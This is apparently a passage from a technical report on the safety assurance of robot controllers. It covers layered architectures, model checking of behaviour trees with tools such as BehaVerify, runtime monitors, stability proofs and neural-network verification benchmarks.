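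In a common design, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The 512 units can therefore be on or off in up to 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) patterns, and each pattern gives the network a different formula for turning distances into commands. Many patterns may be impossible, but an engineer cannot tell which by reading the weights.

According to Gat, each cycle of a robot's lowest layer should take a short, fixed time, any stored state should expire, and the layer should detect when it has failed to do its job. The network meets the first requirement because it performs the same 158,000 or so multiplications for every scan, and the second because it stores no state between cycles. But it cannot detect failure. If a scan is unlike anything in its training data, the network still outputs a speed and a turning rate, with no sign that they are unreliable.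 An assessor can therefore infer from the label "reactive" that a controller responds quickly, but not that it is simple enough to analyse.

### Dividing the work among three layers

At about the same time, at least three research groups arrived at similar designs that combine reactive control with planning. Gat explains the three layers of these designs by the kind of information each one stores. The controller runs the fast sense-act loops and stores almost nothing. The sequencer keeps a record of what has happened and selects which behaviour the controller runs. The deliberator makes predictions and does the slow planning. The layers run as separate processes, so the controller does not have to wait for a plan.

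In the U of pallets, the controller would report that it had made no progress for 20 s. The sequencer would try a stored remedy, such as reversing 3 m and setting off again. If the robot got stuck again, the sequencer would request a route from the deliberator that treated the U as blocked. The controller would continue to stop for people throughout.

This recovery depends on the controller reporting its failure. Gat considers it impossible to design algorithms that never fail on real robots, and asks instead for algorithms that always detect a failure. That is also demanding because, although lack of progress is easy to measure, a scanner that misses a person gives no indication that anything is wrong.

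How the layers communicate also affects how much testing a change requires. Gat quotes Hartley, who found that small changes to a low-level behaviour in a subsumption controller meant redesigning the whole controller. An assessor would then have to repeat most of the tests. In Tooth and Rocky III, two forerunners of the three-layer design, higher layers gave input or advice to the lower ones instead of replacing their output. If a lower layer can handle any advice safely, its test results remain valid when the layer above changes.

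Tooth and Rocky III collected small objects and completed many dozens of trials without failing, whereas Gat found no record of Herbert ever retrieving a can flawlessly. The comparison is suggestive, but Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much more ambitious. Dozens of successes are also weak evidence about rare failures. A robot that fails an average of once in 20 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 60 in a row.

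### A lower layer that refuses requests

A three-layer design prevents slow planning from delaying the controller, but a faulty planner can still request dangerous actions. In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robots in Human Environments*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues gave their robot, Dala, a lower level that rejects such requests. In their test scenario, Dala drives around a construction site, takes photographs and sends them to human inspectors. Its upper level runs hand-written procedures that may contain mistakes. The lower, functional level consists of modules for jobs such as navigation and wheel control, each offering services that the upper level can request. The team constrained when these services may run.

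| Situation | Response of the functional level |
|---|---|
| Request to drive to a goal before the navigation settings and speed are in place | Rejects the request and reports the reason |
| Request to move while the high-resolution camera is taking a picture | Rejects the request and reports the reason |
| Request to send data to an inspector while the robot is moving | Aborts the movement |
| Speed command from the navigation module more than ten clock ticks old | Aborts the movement |

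Some of these constraints protect picture quality or the radio link. The age limit helps prevent collisions by stopping the robot from driving at a speed calculated from old sensor data. However, a tick lasts at least 10 ms and can last longer if a component is slow. If ticks stretched to 50 ms, a robot travelling at 2 m/s could cover 1 m on an old command before the limit took effect.

An earlier version of the system used a separate filter, which inferred the robot's state by monitoring requests and reports. The filter's record could differ from the actual state of the modules. The newer version combines the modules and the constraints in a single model, which engineers can analyse before the robot runs.

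Constraints can cause a deadlock, in which components wait for one another forever. Bensalem and colleagues used D-Finder, a verification tool, to find one in the navigation module, whose design had seemed correct. The module had aborted a drive and was waiting to start its Stop service. Stop could not start while two earlier services were active, those services needed another clock tick to proceed, and the clock could not tick until the module had dealt with the Stop request. They fixed this by letting the rest of the clock run while one part waited. In the original design, the same clock appears to have measured the age of the speed command, so the deadlock would also have disabled the age limit.

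The method guarantees only the constraints that somebody has written. Bensalem and colleagues proved that a substantial part of the functional level was free of deadlocks, but this does not prove that the code inside each service calculates the right answer. For example, a navigation module could produce a dangerous speed on time and still satisfy every constraint in the table.

### Language models as planners

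In some newer robots, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can do the deliberator's job while a fast learned policy controls the motors. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that general-purpose AI models have become remarkably good at running robots, but that versatile robots remain unreliable. Most robots in use still repeat a single task, but humanoid shipments are growing quickly, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026.

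Dala's approach suits the output of a language model quite well. Suppose a worker tells the inspection robot to photograph the boiler gauges, and the model responds with a list of requests, such as "go to gauge 4" and "take picture". The functional level can check each request against its constraints, whether a person, a conventional planner or a language model wrote the list. A learned policy is harder to check this way because it outputs a new speed and turning rate ten times a second, and whether a speed such as 1.2 m/s is dangerous depends on where people are at that moment.

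Checking requests one at a time will miss some bad plans. The language model might send the robot to wait beside a gauge next to an emergency exit. The route is clear, the speed is low and the robot hits nobody, but it blocks the exit when the fire alarm sounds. The functional level can prevent this only if someone has identified the hazard and added a rule against stopping there. The model might recognise the danger from a camera image, but the developer cannot rely on that in the safety case without showing how often it does so.

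Rachman and colleagues illustrate the reliability problem with a hypothetical robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. If only one mistake in 1,000 is dangerous, the robot makes a dangerous mistake every ten days, or about 0.004 an hour. That is roughly 4,000 times the highest failure rate allowed in PL d, which is one in a million per hour. Improving the robot's reliability to 99.9% would still leave it about 400 times over the limit. At 99%, a separate safety function would have to catch all but about one in 4,000 of the dangerous mistakes to meet the limit.

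### Where the safety function belongs

The safety function should sit below every layer that plans or learns. It should have its own sensor and direct control of the brake, and no other layer should be able to suppress or delay it. On a free-flying spacecraft, where braking requires thrust, the safety function needs a safe manoeuvre instead of a brake.

| Part of the inspection robot | What the developer may trust it to do |
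|---|---|
| Deliberator, including a language model | Propose goals and routes |
| Sequencer | Choose behaviours and request lower speeds |
| Functional-level checks | Refuse requests that break a written constraint |
| Controller, hand-written or learned | Steer and carry out the task |
| Safety function | Stop the robot in time |

A developer can test this arrangement by imagining that each part above the safety function sends the worst possible command at the worst possible moment. If the safety property still holds, that part does not need a performance level for that property. Otherwise, it belongs to the safety function and must meet the target failure rate. In Brooks's 1986 robot, the Collide module would pass this test, but Runaway, which a higher layer can suppress, would fail.

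The inspection robot's scanner cannot detect a wet floor, and this case shows why the test is worth doing. A higher layer could send a warning whenever the floor is wet, but safety would then depend on the warning arriving. If the layer instead sends permission to drive fast whenever the floor is dry, that permission must be correct. Both designs make the source of the message part of the safety function. A developer who does not want to assure that source can assume that the floor is always wet, which limits the robot to 1.26 m/s when a person is 3.8 m away.

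## Proving properties of hand-written behaviours

Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, but for a small set of hand-written behaviours, a developer can often prove that a safety property holds in every case. The proof applies to a model of the controller, so an assessor has to examine what the model contains as well as what the developer proved about it.

### How a model checker works

Model checking is an automatic search through every state a model can reach. The model consists of starting states and a rule that determines which states can follow each state. To check a safety property AG φ, the checker takes the starting states, adds every state that can follow them, and repeats until no new states appear. If φ is true in all of them, it holds in every run, however long. If φ is false in any of them, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a path from a starting state to a state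 where φ is false. Engineers have used the method on flight control, spacecraft controllers and satellite positioning, according to *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023).

For example, a model of the behaviour tree with the battery fault needs only three facts: whether the battery is over 20%, whether the path is clear, and whether the robot is moving. It therefore has eight possible states. The property to check is that the robot is stationary after any tick in which the path is blocked. The checker starts with a charged battery and a clear path, then tries every possible change to both before the next tick. It finds a counterexample when the battery is low and the path is blocked, because the tree ticks "recharge" and the robot drives. If the engineer moves the path check to the front of the Sequence, the same search finds no violation.

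Numeric values make the search much larger. Three 8-bit sensor readings have 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations. Many checkers therefore store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compact charts of yes-or-no questions about individual bits. For example, a single question about the top bit identifies all 128 values of an 8-bit reading that are 128 or higher.

### RAVON's speed control

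Proetzsch and colleagues used model checking on the part of the off-road robot RAVON that slows and stops it. They rewrote the relevant behaviours in Quartz, a programming language with precisely defined timing, and checked eight specifications. One requires that the output speed never exceed the speed the higher layers request. Another requires an output speed of zero whenever the laser scanner measures an obstacle at or inside the stop distance.

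RAVON averages competing commands in proportion to their activity, and an active slow-down behaviour also inhibits the component above it. Suppose the higher layers request 2 m/s with activity 1, and the slow-down behaviour proposes 0 m/s with activity s. The inhibition reduces the weight of the request to 1 − s, so the output is

u = [(1 − s) × 2 + s × 0] / [(1 − s) + s] = 2(1 − s).

The vehicle slows to 1.5 m/s at s = 0.25 and to 0.8 m/s at s = 0.6, and it stops at s = 1.

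The BDD-based checker could not handle floating-point numbers, so the team used whole numbers with a fixed number of bits.

| Bits per number | Reachable states | Time for all eight specifications | BDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.95 s | 453 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 1.59 s | 10,012 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2.54 s | 10,063 |
| 6 | 524,288 | 3.87 s | 10,521 |
| 7 | 4.2 million | 5.54 s | 15,399 |
| 8 | 33.6 million | 8.85 s | 49,500 |

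Each extra bit multiplied the number of states by eight. From 3 to 8 bits, the number of states grew almost 33,000-fold but the time only about ninefold, on a Pentium 4 computer with 512 MB of memory. That is impressive for this part of the controller, but the last bit more than tripled the number of BDD nodes, so the trend does not show that 16 bits would be practical. Proetzsch and colleagues expected the whole behaviour network to need better methods because of its enormous number of states.

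The checker also helped during design, when the team considered replacing the weighted average with a rule that selects the most active behaviour and found that some specifications then failed. In the example above, the request has the larger weight, 0.75, at s = 0.25, and the vehicle continues at 2 m/s. At s = 0.6, the rule selects the slow-down behaviour and the command drops straight to zero. The vehicle never slows gradually, although one specification requires an intermediate speed when the roll angle is moderately high. Proetzsch and colleagues found this fault in one version of the rule. In another, the output speed could exceed the requested speed. A test that only placed obstacles inside the stop distance might have missed both faults.

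The proof covers only the path from the sensor reading to the speed command. If the camera misses a ditch, it reports a large distance, so the specification still holds when the vehicle drives into the ditch. A speed command of zero also does not mean the vehicle has stopped. From 3 m/s, RAVON would need 1.1 m to stop if it braked at 4 m/s², and 2.25 m if wet grass halved the braking. On its steepest slopes, at 45 degrees, the tyres need a friction coefficient of at least 1 just to keep the vehicle from sliding.

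The stop distance is a parameter in the specification. A checker would accept either 5 cm or 5 m if the code and the specification used the same value. The developer therefore needs a separate calculation, like the one that gave 1.7 m for the inspection robot, to show that the distance is long enough. Some proofs include this physical reasoning. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) find that which control decisions keep a robot clear of obstacles depends on the physical capabilities of both the robot and the obstacles.

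### Checking behaviour trees with BehaVerify

RAVON's developers had to rewrite their behaviours in another language before they could check them. Tools for behaviour trees automate more of this work. One such tool, *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), takes one text file containing the tree, a model of its environment and the specifications, and produces a model for nuXmv, an existing model checker. nuXmv then either confirms each specification or returns a counterexample. BehaVerify can also generate Python code to run the tree on a robot, and Haskell code that serves as a reference for testing the Python.

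The user describes the environment by listing what may change between ticks. For example, a drone on a 20 by 20 grid moves north, south, east or west at each tick, and the checker explores every choice. The AF property "the drone always eventually reaches its goal" is false, because the drone could fly north and south forever. The AG EF property "the drone can always still reach its goal" is true, because every square has a route to the goal. An assessor who reads "BehaVerify proved that the drone reaches its goal" should ask which property the developer checked.

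BehaVerify calculates the result of a whole tick of the tree and treats it as one step, rather than using a separate step for each visit to a node. This loses no information relevant to the specifications, because each node runs at most once per tick in an order fixed by the tree. In a benchmark with 263 nodes, checking one type of specification took 0.11 s with one step per tick and 53 s with one step per node visit. At 519 nodes, the node-by-node method exceeded the five-minute limit, while BehaVerify's method handled 2,055 nodes in 2.24 s.

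BehaVerify's developers have also compared it with MoVe4BT, in *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024). Their 2026 study added BT2BIP and BT2Fiacre, which comes from Ingrand's work.

| Other tool | Task | BehaVerify | Other tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoVe4BT | A chain of checks that grows with the tree | 20,000 nodes in 32 s | Handled 200 nodes, no result at 250 |
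| BT2Fiacre | Keeping a drone below a height limit | 87 s, or 0.5 s after a rewrite of the tree | No result in five minutes for either version |
| BT2BIP | Specifications about sequences of events in larger trees | Completed | Timed out |

These results favour BehaVerify, but the comparison is not neutral. The tools give the same node types slightly different meanings, so the team had to compare them on equivalent rather than identical trees. The team also could not get the published BT2BIP software to run in its test environment, so only the BehaVerify half of that comparison is reproducible. MoVe4BT and BT2BIP can model nodes that truly run in parallel, which BehaVerify cannot.

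The drone comparison also exposed a fault that matters more than the timings. The drone should land when its battery becomes critical. In the team's recreated tree, some nodes store which child was running and resume there at the next tick. When the battery becomes low, the drone starts to navigate. If the battery then becomes critical, the tree resumes the navigation without rechecking the battery, so the drone does not land. BT2Fiacre could have expressed the landing property, but nobody had included the battery in its checks.

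A specification can also be stricter than the developer intended. In *BehaVerify*, an earlier paper on the tool, Serbinowska and Johnson (2022) checked the controller of an underwater robot that should surface after certain warnings. They first required each of five warnings to trigger its own surfacing task, which held only for the low-battery warning. They then required each warning to trigger any of the surfacing tasks, which held for all but the "home reached" warning. If the hazard is that the robot stays underwater, the second requirement is the relevant one. The first would matter only if the surfacing tasks differed in a way that affects safety.

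BehaVerify assumes that every node returns immediately and that the environment changes only between ticks. Neither is exactly true on a robot. If a tick of the inspection robot's tree took 50 ms because of a slow camera node, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 8 cm during the tick. The developer can add this distance to the safety margin, but only after measuring the longest tick. BehaVerify also accepts trees with a neural network in a leaf, but checking the network itself raises separate problems.

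### Generating a monitor from a specification

When a specification depends on conditions that the developer cannot guarantee in advance, the robot can check it while running. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how BehaVerify turns a specification into a monitor, which is a small state machine. After each observation, the monitor computes which of the machine's states are still possible. If none remain, the robot has violated the specification. If the machine can reach a state from which every future is acceptable, the specification is certain to hold. Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

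For a specification such as "the next square is never an obstacle", the machine needs only one state, where it stays while the next square is free. When the next square contains an obstacle, no possible state remains and the monitor reports a violation. The tree must then respond, and the developer resets the monitor so it can detect later violations.

The team tested this on a simulated drone that normally moves two squares at a time. One monitor detects when the drone would land on an obstacle, and another detects when it is about to reverse direction, which could trap it in a loop. In either case, the drone moves only one square. The obstacle monitor checks the landing square but not the square in between. The team had verified an earlier controller for single-square moves, so the safety of the square in between presumably depends on that controller.

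The monitors ran about as fast as those from Copilot, a NASA tool for the same purpose. Copilot's loop monitor reported violations one step late, a documented feature of the tool. On the inspection robot, a delay of one 0.1 s control cycle would add 0.2 m to the stopping distance at top speed.

BehaVerify can also translate a monitor back into its own modelling language, so nuXmv can check the tree and the monitor together before the robot runs. The checker found a crash without the obstacle monitor, and the team verified that the drone avoids obstacles when the monitor is in place. Proving that the drone always reaches its destination was much harder, taking about 25 minutes on a 9 by 9 grid. Because this was the easiest grid for the task, the team did not complete the proof for any other. For the larger grids, they proved only that the drone avoids obstacles.

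### Stability as a basis for subsumption

Model checking with BDDs requires a finite set of states, so the developer has to divide distances and speeds into steps. A stability proof can treat them as continuous. An equilibrium is a state the robot stays in unless something disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a robot that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the robot also converges to it. In Lyapunov's method, the engineer looks for a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and shows that V decreases whenever the robot is away from the equilibrium. A robot that starts close enough must then converge to the equilibrium, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

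Suppose the inspection robot should halt 1 m from a gauge, and e is its distance from the halting point in metres. A behaviour drives it towards that point at a speed of 0.5e, so ė = −0.5e. The function V = e² then changes at the rate 2eė = −e², which is negative except at e = 0, so the robot converges to the halting point. V also gives a safety bound. Because V never increases, a robot that starts 2 m from the halting point never moves more than 2 m away from it.

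Harper and Winfield proposed designing behaviours in this way. In their procedure, Direct Lyapunov Design, the designer reverses the usual order by choosing V first and then searching for a control function that fits it. A motor produces force, which determines acceleration rather than speed. In the example, acceleration is absent from the first derivative of V but appears in the second, 2ė² + 2eë. Harper and Winfield therefore extended Lyapunov's theory to second order, so that a designer can define a stable behaviour directly in terms of the force demanded from the motors.

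Harper and Winfield, in *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, extend the idea to a whole subsumption controller. They use Connell's version, in which each module produces an output and suppresses any lower-priority modules only in some states. They chose it partly because an analyst can trace a wrong motor command to the module responsible.

Proving that each module is stable would not be enough, because switching between stable behaviours can be unstable. Suppose two errors, x and y, describe the robot's state. Behaviour A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and behaviour B changes it to (0, 2x). Either one alone brings both errors to zero in two steps. If the controller alternates between them, starting with B, the error doubles at every step, from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8). Harper and Winfield's method therefore also derives the arrangement of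 the modules, using principles intended to minimise interference between them.

Harper and Winfield's proposal covers only part of what this report calls reactive control. They exclude learned components because a safety argument based on generalising from examples is hard to defend. They cover only priority-based switching, so the theory does not apply directly to RAVON's weighted averages. They leave a full theory of how modules combine into layers for later research. They demonstrate the method on a simulated aircraft, so it still needs evidence from physical robots with noisy sensors and delays.

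Delays can invalidate an otherwise correct stability proof. In continuous time, the halting behaviour is stable for any positive gain k in the rule "speed equals ke", where e is the error. If the controller updates the speed only every 0.1 s, each cycle multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1k. The error shrinks at k = 0.5, where this factor is 0.95, but at k = 25 the factor is −1.5, so the robot overshoots the halting point by a larger distance each time.

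### Adding sensor failures and probabilities

The proofs so far give a yes-or-no answer under fixed assumptions. Real sensors fail and wheels slip, so developers also need to know which failures a controller tolerates and how often a mission will succeed.

*Tool-Assisted Verification of Behaviour Networks* (Armbrust, Kiekbusch and colleagues) models a behaviour network as a set of finite-state automata and describes software to help developers do this. An engineer can represent a failing sensor as another automaton. For the inspection robot, the scanner would have a "working" state, in which it reports the true distance, and a "blind" state, in which it reports a clear path whatever is ahead. If the scanner may become blind at any tick, the checker soon finds a run in which the robot hits a person. The counterexample disappears if the safety brake has its own scanner and at most one scanner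 is assumed to be blind at a time.

That result shows that the robot tolerates one blind scanner, but not how often both will be blind. As in the earlier fault tree, shared causes matter most. If each scanner misses a person once in 10,000 encounters and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But if one miss in 100 has a cause that affects both scanners, such as very dark clothing, the rate rises to about one in a million.

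Developers can also predict the success rate of a whole mission by combining the robot's program with a probabilistic model of its environment and calculating how uncertainty builds up as the mission proceeds. In a simplified case, each leg of a journey adds an independent position error along one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. After four legs the standard deviation is 0.4 m, and the robot has a 79% chance of being within 0.5 m of its target along that axis. If the standard deviation per leg is actually 0.25 m, the chance falls to 68%.

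The developer can then compare the prediction with runs of the real robot. Suppose the model predicts a 72% success rate for one mission, and the robot succeeds in 70% of 40 runs. For another mission, the model predicts 85%, and the robot succeeds in 83% of 106 runs. Both predictions are within two percentage points of the observed rates, but there are too few runs to confirm that the model is this accurate. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a success rate p observed in n runs is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n).

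| Predicted | Observed | Runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 70% | 40 | 56% to 84% |
| 85% | 83% | 106 | 76% to 90% |

Any prediction between 56% and 84% would agree with the 40 runs. If the true success rate were only 60%, the robot would still have about a one in eight chance of doing this well. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side would take about 2,000 runs. The 40 runs would be good evidence that the predictions are not badly wrong, and the 106 runs would be somewhat stronger evidence. Neither comparison would justify relying on the method to distinguish a mission with a 72% chance of success from one with a 65% chance.

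Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property holds by simulating random runs of a model and counting how many satisfy it. This is practical because a computer can run a model far more often than a team can run a robot. A standard bound gives the number of runs as n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence, this comes to about 18,400 runs, however many states the model has. The bound is far less helpful for rare events, because estimating a failure probability to within one in ten million would take about 180 trillion runs at the same confidence.

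*AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to ROS 2, a software framework that connects the parts of a robot's program. Engineers describe the components and the behaviour tree in an extended form of a standard state-machine language, and the tool translates the whole system for existing statistical model checkers. In a case study of a robot that handles objects, it found faults in less than a second. The model includes the messages between components, which is useful because a correct behaviour tree can still act on a message that arrives late. The result is still an estimate about the model, and engineers must supply realistic probabilities for delays and failures.

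Model checking can also run on the robot itself. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) uses a small checker to search through short sequences of movements, based on the robot's current laser scan. This let the robot plan several steps ahead in a dead end, which works better there than reacting one step at a time. It could help the inspection robot escape from the U of pallets. The checker here chooses movements, and its result is valid only while the scan matches the surroundings. A person who walks into the planned path is not in the model until the next scan, so the robot still needs its separate safety stop.

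### How proofs go wrong

A specification is vacuously true if its condition never occurs. Suppose the inspection robot must stop whenever the measured distance is 3.8 or less, but the software stores distances in millimetres and the scanner cannot measure anything nearer than 50 mm. The condition never occurs, so the specification is true even if the robot never stops. For each RAVON specification of the form AG(φ → ψ), Proetzsch and colleagues guarded against this by also checking EF φ, which means that the condition φ can occur. In the example, EF φ would fail and reveal the mistake. The check would not have found the drone's battery fault, because it cannot reveal a missing specification.

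Rounding can change the distance at which a robot reacts. If a model rounds distances to the nearest metre, a threshold of 3.78 m becomes 4. If the rule is "stop when the distance is less than 4", a reading of 3.6 m also rounds to 4 and the robot continues. It stops only when the reading falls below 3.5 m, 28 cm too late. If the rule is "4 or less", the robot stops from just under 4.5 m, which is safe but early. RAVON's stop specifications use "or less", the safer choice. With 8 bits covering a range of 25.5 m, each step is 10 cm and the error is much smaller. The developer should still add this error to the safety margin and examine the code that converts sensor readings to whole numbers, which in RAVON lay outside the verified module.

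A proof also loses its value if the model no longer matches the code. Proetzsch and colleagues reduced this risk by generating C code from the verified program and connecting its output directly to the vehicle's motion control. BehaVerify similarly generates Python from the file it checks, but moving the tree to another library can change how it behaves. Serbinowska and colleagues note that a Sequence in PyTrees, the Python library they use, corresponds to a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, a common C++ library. A programmer who copies the tree but selects the wrong type of sequence may remove the repeated safety check without changing the tree's shape.

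Changes in timing are harder to notice because they may leave the program's logic untouched. Suppose a developer proves that the inspection robot sends a brake command within three ticks of detecting an obstacle. At 0.1 s per tick, this takes at most 0.3 s. If someone later slows the loop to 0.2 s to make room for a new camera, the proof about ticks still holds, but the delay can reach 0.6 s and the robot travels up to 0.6 m further before braking.

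One remedy is to check the model's assumptions during operation. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) proposes verifying a timed model of the robot and its environment, and then using the same model to build a monitor for those assumptions. For the inspection robot, such a monitor could compare the time between ticks with the assumed 0.1 s and stop the robot if the loop ran late. It would need its own clock, because a monitor that measured time by counting ticks could not detect longer gaps between them.

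## Checking what a learned policy can output

Once training ends, a learned policy is a fixed calculation made of multiplications, additions and one simple operation at each unit. A developer can therefore prove limits on its output, even though it has no readable rules to copy into a model checker. A verifier takes a region of inputs, calculates bounds on the network's output across that region, and compares the bounds with the safety property.

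### Bounding a small network

The on-or-off units described earlier are called ReLU units, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with two such units sets the inspection robot's speed as it creeps up to its halting point in front of a gauge. If d is the remaining distance in metres, the speed in m/s is

u = 2·ReLU(d) − 2·ReLU(d − 0.2).

The property to prove is that u is at most 0.5 whenever d is between 0.2 and 0.6. In that range both units pass on their inputs unchanged, so u = 2d − 2(d − 0.2) = 0.4 and the property holds. Nobody can simplify a network of several hundred units by hand like this, so a verifier needs an automated method.

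The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit, one layer at a time. Here ReLU(d) lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and ReLU(d − 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.4. The upper bound on u is therefore 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0 = 1.2, and the lower bound is 2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the speed stays within a limit of 0.5. A speed of 1.2 would require d to be 0.6 in one unit and 0.2 in the other at once, which is impossible.

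Splitting the input region reduces this error. For a piece of width w, the upper bound is 0.4 + 2w. Eight equal pieces are each 0.05 m wide and give bounds of 0.3 to 0.5, which proves the property. Seven pieces would give an upper bound of 0.51, which is too high to prove it. Splitting works well for one input but requires much more computation for many. Eight pieces for each of five inputs make 32,768 regions, and eight for each of the 360 distances in a laser scan make about 10³²⁵.

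A linear bound avoids the splitting by expressing each unit's output as a formula in d instead of two numbers. When the verifier subtracts 2(d − 0.2) from 2d, the d terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.4.

This is harder when a unit can be on or off within the region. If d can be as low as 0.1, the input x = d − 0.2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, and ReLU(x) bends at zero. The verifier has to enclose the bent line between two straight ones. Both 0 and x are valid lower lines, since ReLU(x) is never below either. The upper bound on u is 1.2 with 0 as the lower line and 0.4 with x. Modern verifiers search for the lines that give the tightest bound.

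### Exact solvers and branch-and-bound

An exact solver considers each pattern of on and off units separately and uses standard methods to find the maximum of that pattern's linear formula. The number of patterns doubles with every unit, so 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to exact solving.

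*Reluplex* (2017) describes a solver that postpones these choices. It first treats the network as a linear problem, then repairs any values that break the ReLU rule, and splits a unit into its two states only after five repairs. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds often left each remaining unit with only one possible state.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The networks chose among five outputs: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Together they took up less than 3 MB and replaced a lookup table of over 2 GB. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

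Reluplex proved several important properties, though slowly. It took about 110 hours in total to prove a property about the score for "no alert" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. That proof covered 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Another property failed on 35 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the property was written without accounting for this.

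Most leading verifiers now use branch-and-bound. They calculate a quick bound for the whole region and stop if it proves the property. Otherwise they look for an input that violates the property. If they find none, they split the problem, either by dividing the region or by treating a unit's on and off states as separate cases, and repeat the process on each part. Given unlimited time, this settles almost any question about a ReLU network, but in practice the verifier may run out of time first.

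### Sizes and times in 2026

Neural network verification tools compete each year on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a violation in 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Result |
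|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | Three tools solved all |
| Stability of a learned drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | Two tools solved all, and no other tool proved any |
| Indoor camera images | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | Three tools solved 99 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | The winner proved 123 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | The winner proved all |

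Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Reluplex averaged well over two hours per network on the property about distant aircraft, whereas α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 116 s per case, completed many of the proofs in about 2 s. Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, but much of it comes from better bounds, which greatly reduce the number of splits.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Most of the tools that tried the drone problem failed on it, although its network has only 275 parameters, while the winning tool handled VGG-16, which is 500,000 times larger. Some of the VGG-16 cases involved changing only a single pixel of one image, whereas the drone problem covered whole regions of the drone's possible states.

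Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including one by α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, partly because a bug spoiled its counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes with no evidence that can be checked. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but false proofs would be hard to detect because the designers of that problem had removed the cases with easily found violations. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. For a safety claim, an assessor should ask for the same verdict from two independently written tools.

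### Networks inside behaviour trees

A robot's neural network often works inside a larger controller, which the developer also has to check. In *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) extended the BehaVerify tool to behaviour trees whose leaves contain neural networks, and verified safety and liveness properties for several such trees. In a grid-world example, the network had over 6 million possible input states. Another example used five networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. *On Behavior Trees and their Verification*, a dissertation on the tool, describes this example as a simplified version of ACAS Xu.

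BehaVerify can convert a network into a table by running it on every possible input and storing the action it chooses. The model checker then uses only the table, so the result is exact and the computation needed for checking does not depend on the size of the network. This method works only for networks with few inputs and few possible values for each. Even if the inspection robot's 360 laser distances were each rounded to "near" or "far", the table would need about 10¹⁰⁸ entries. BehaVerify can also encode the network's layers as formulas, which avoids the table but makes model checking harder.

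Serbinowska and colleagues (2026) used the table method on a drone that flies to random goals on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and the other with 99.95%. The checker proved in under a second that neither network ever flies the drone into an obstacle. For the network with 100% accuracy, it also proved that the drone always reaches any goal that is not itself an obstacle. With the other network, the drone could get stuck before reaching its goal because the network kept choosing an action that made no progress.

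This fault appears only when each action determines the next input. Bounds on a single output would not have revealed it, since staying still for one step is safe.

### Following the robot for many steps

Closed-loop reachability calculates where the robot could be after each step. The verifier takes the set of possible starting states, bounds the commands the network could give in those states, and uses a model of the robot's motion to calculate the next set. It then repeats this from the new set. If no set includes an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the steps checked.

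With the small network, the robot updates its speed every 0.1 s, so the next distance is d − 0.1u. Suppose the robot starts between 0.5 m and 0.6 m from the stopping point. The table compares the true range of its distance with the range calculated from interval bounds.

| Time | True range of d (m) | Calculated range of d (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.1 s | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
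| 0.3 s | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| 0.5 s | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.62 |
| 0.6 s | 0.26 to 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.69 |

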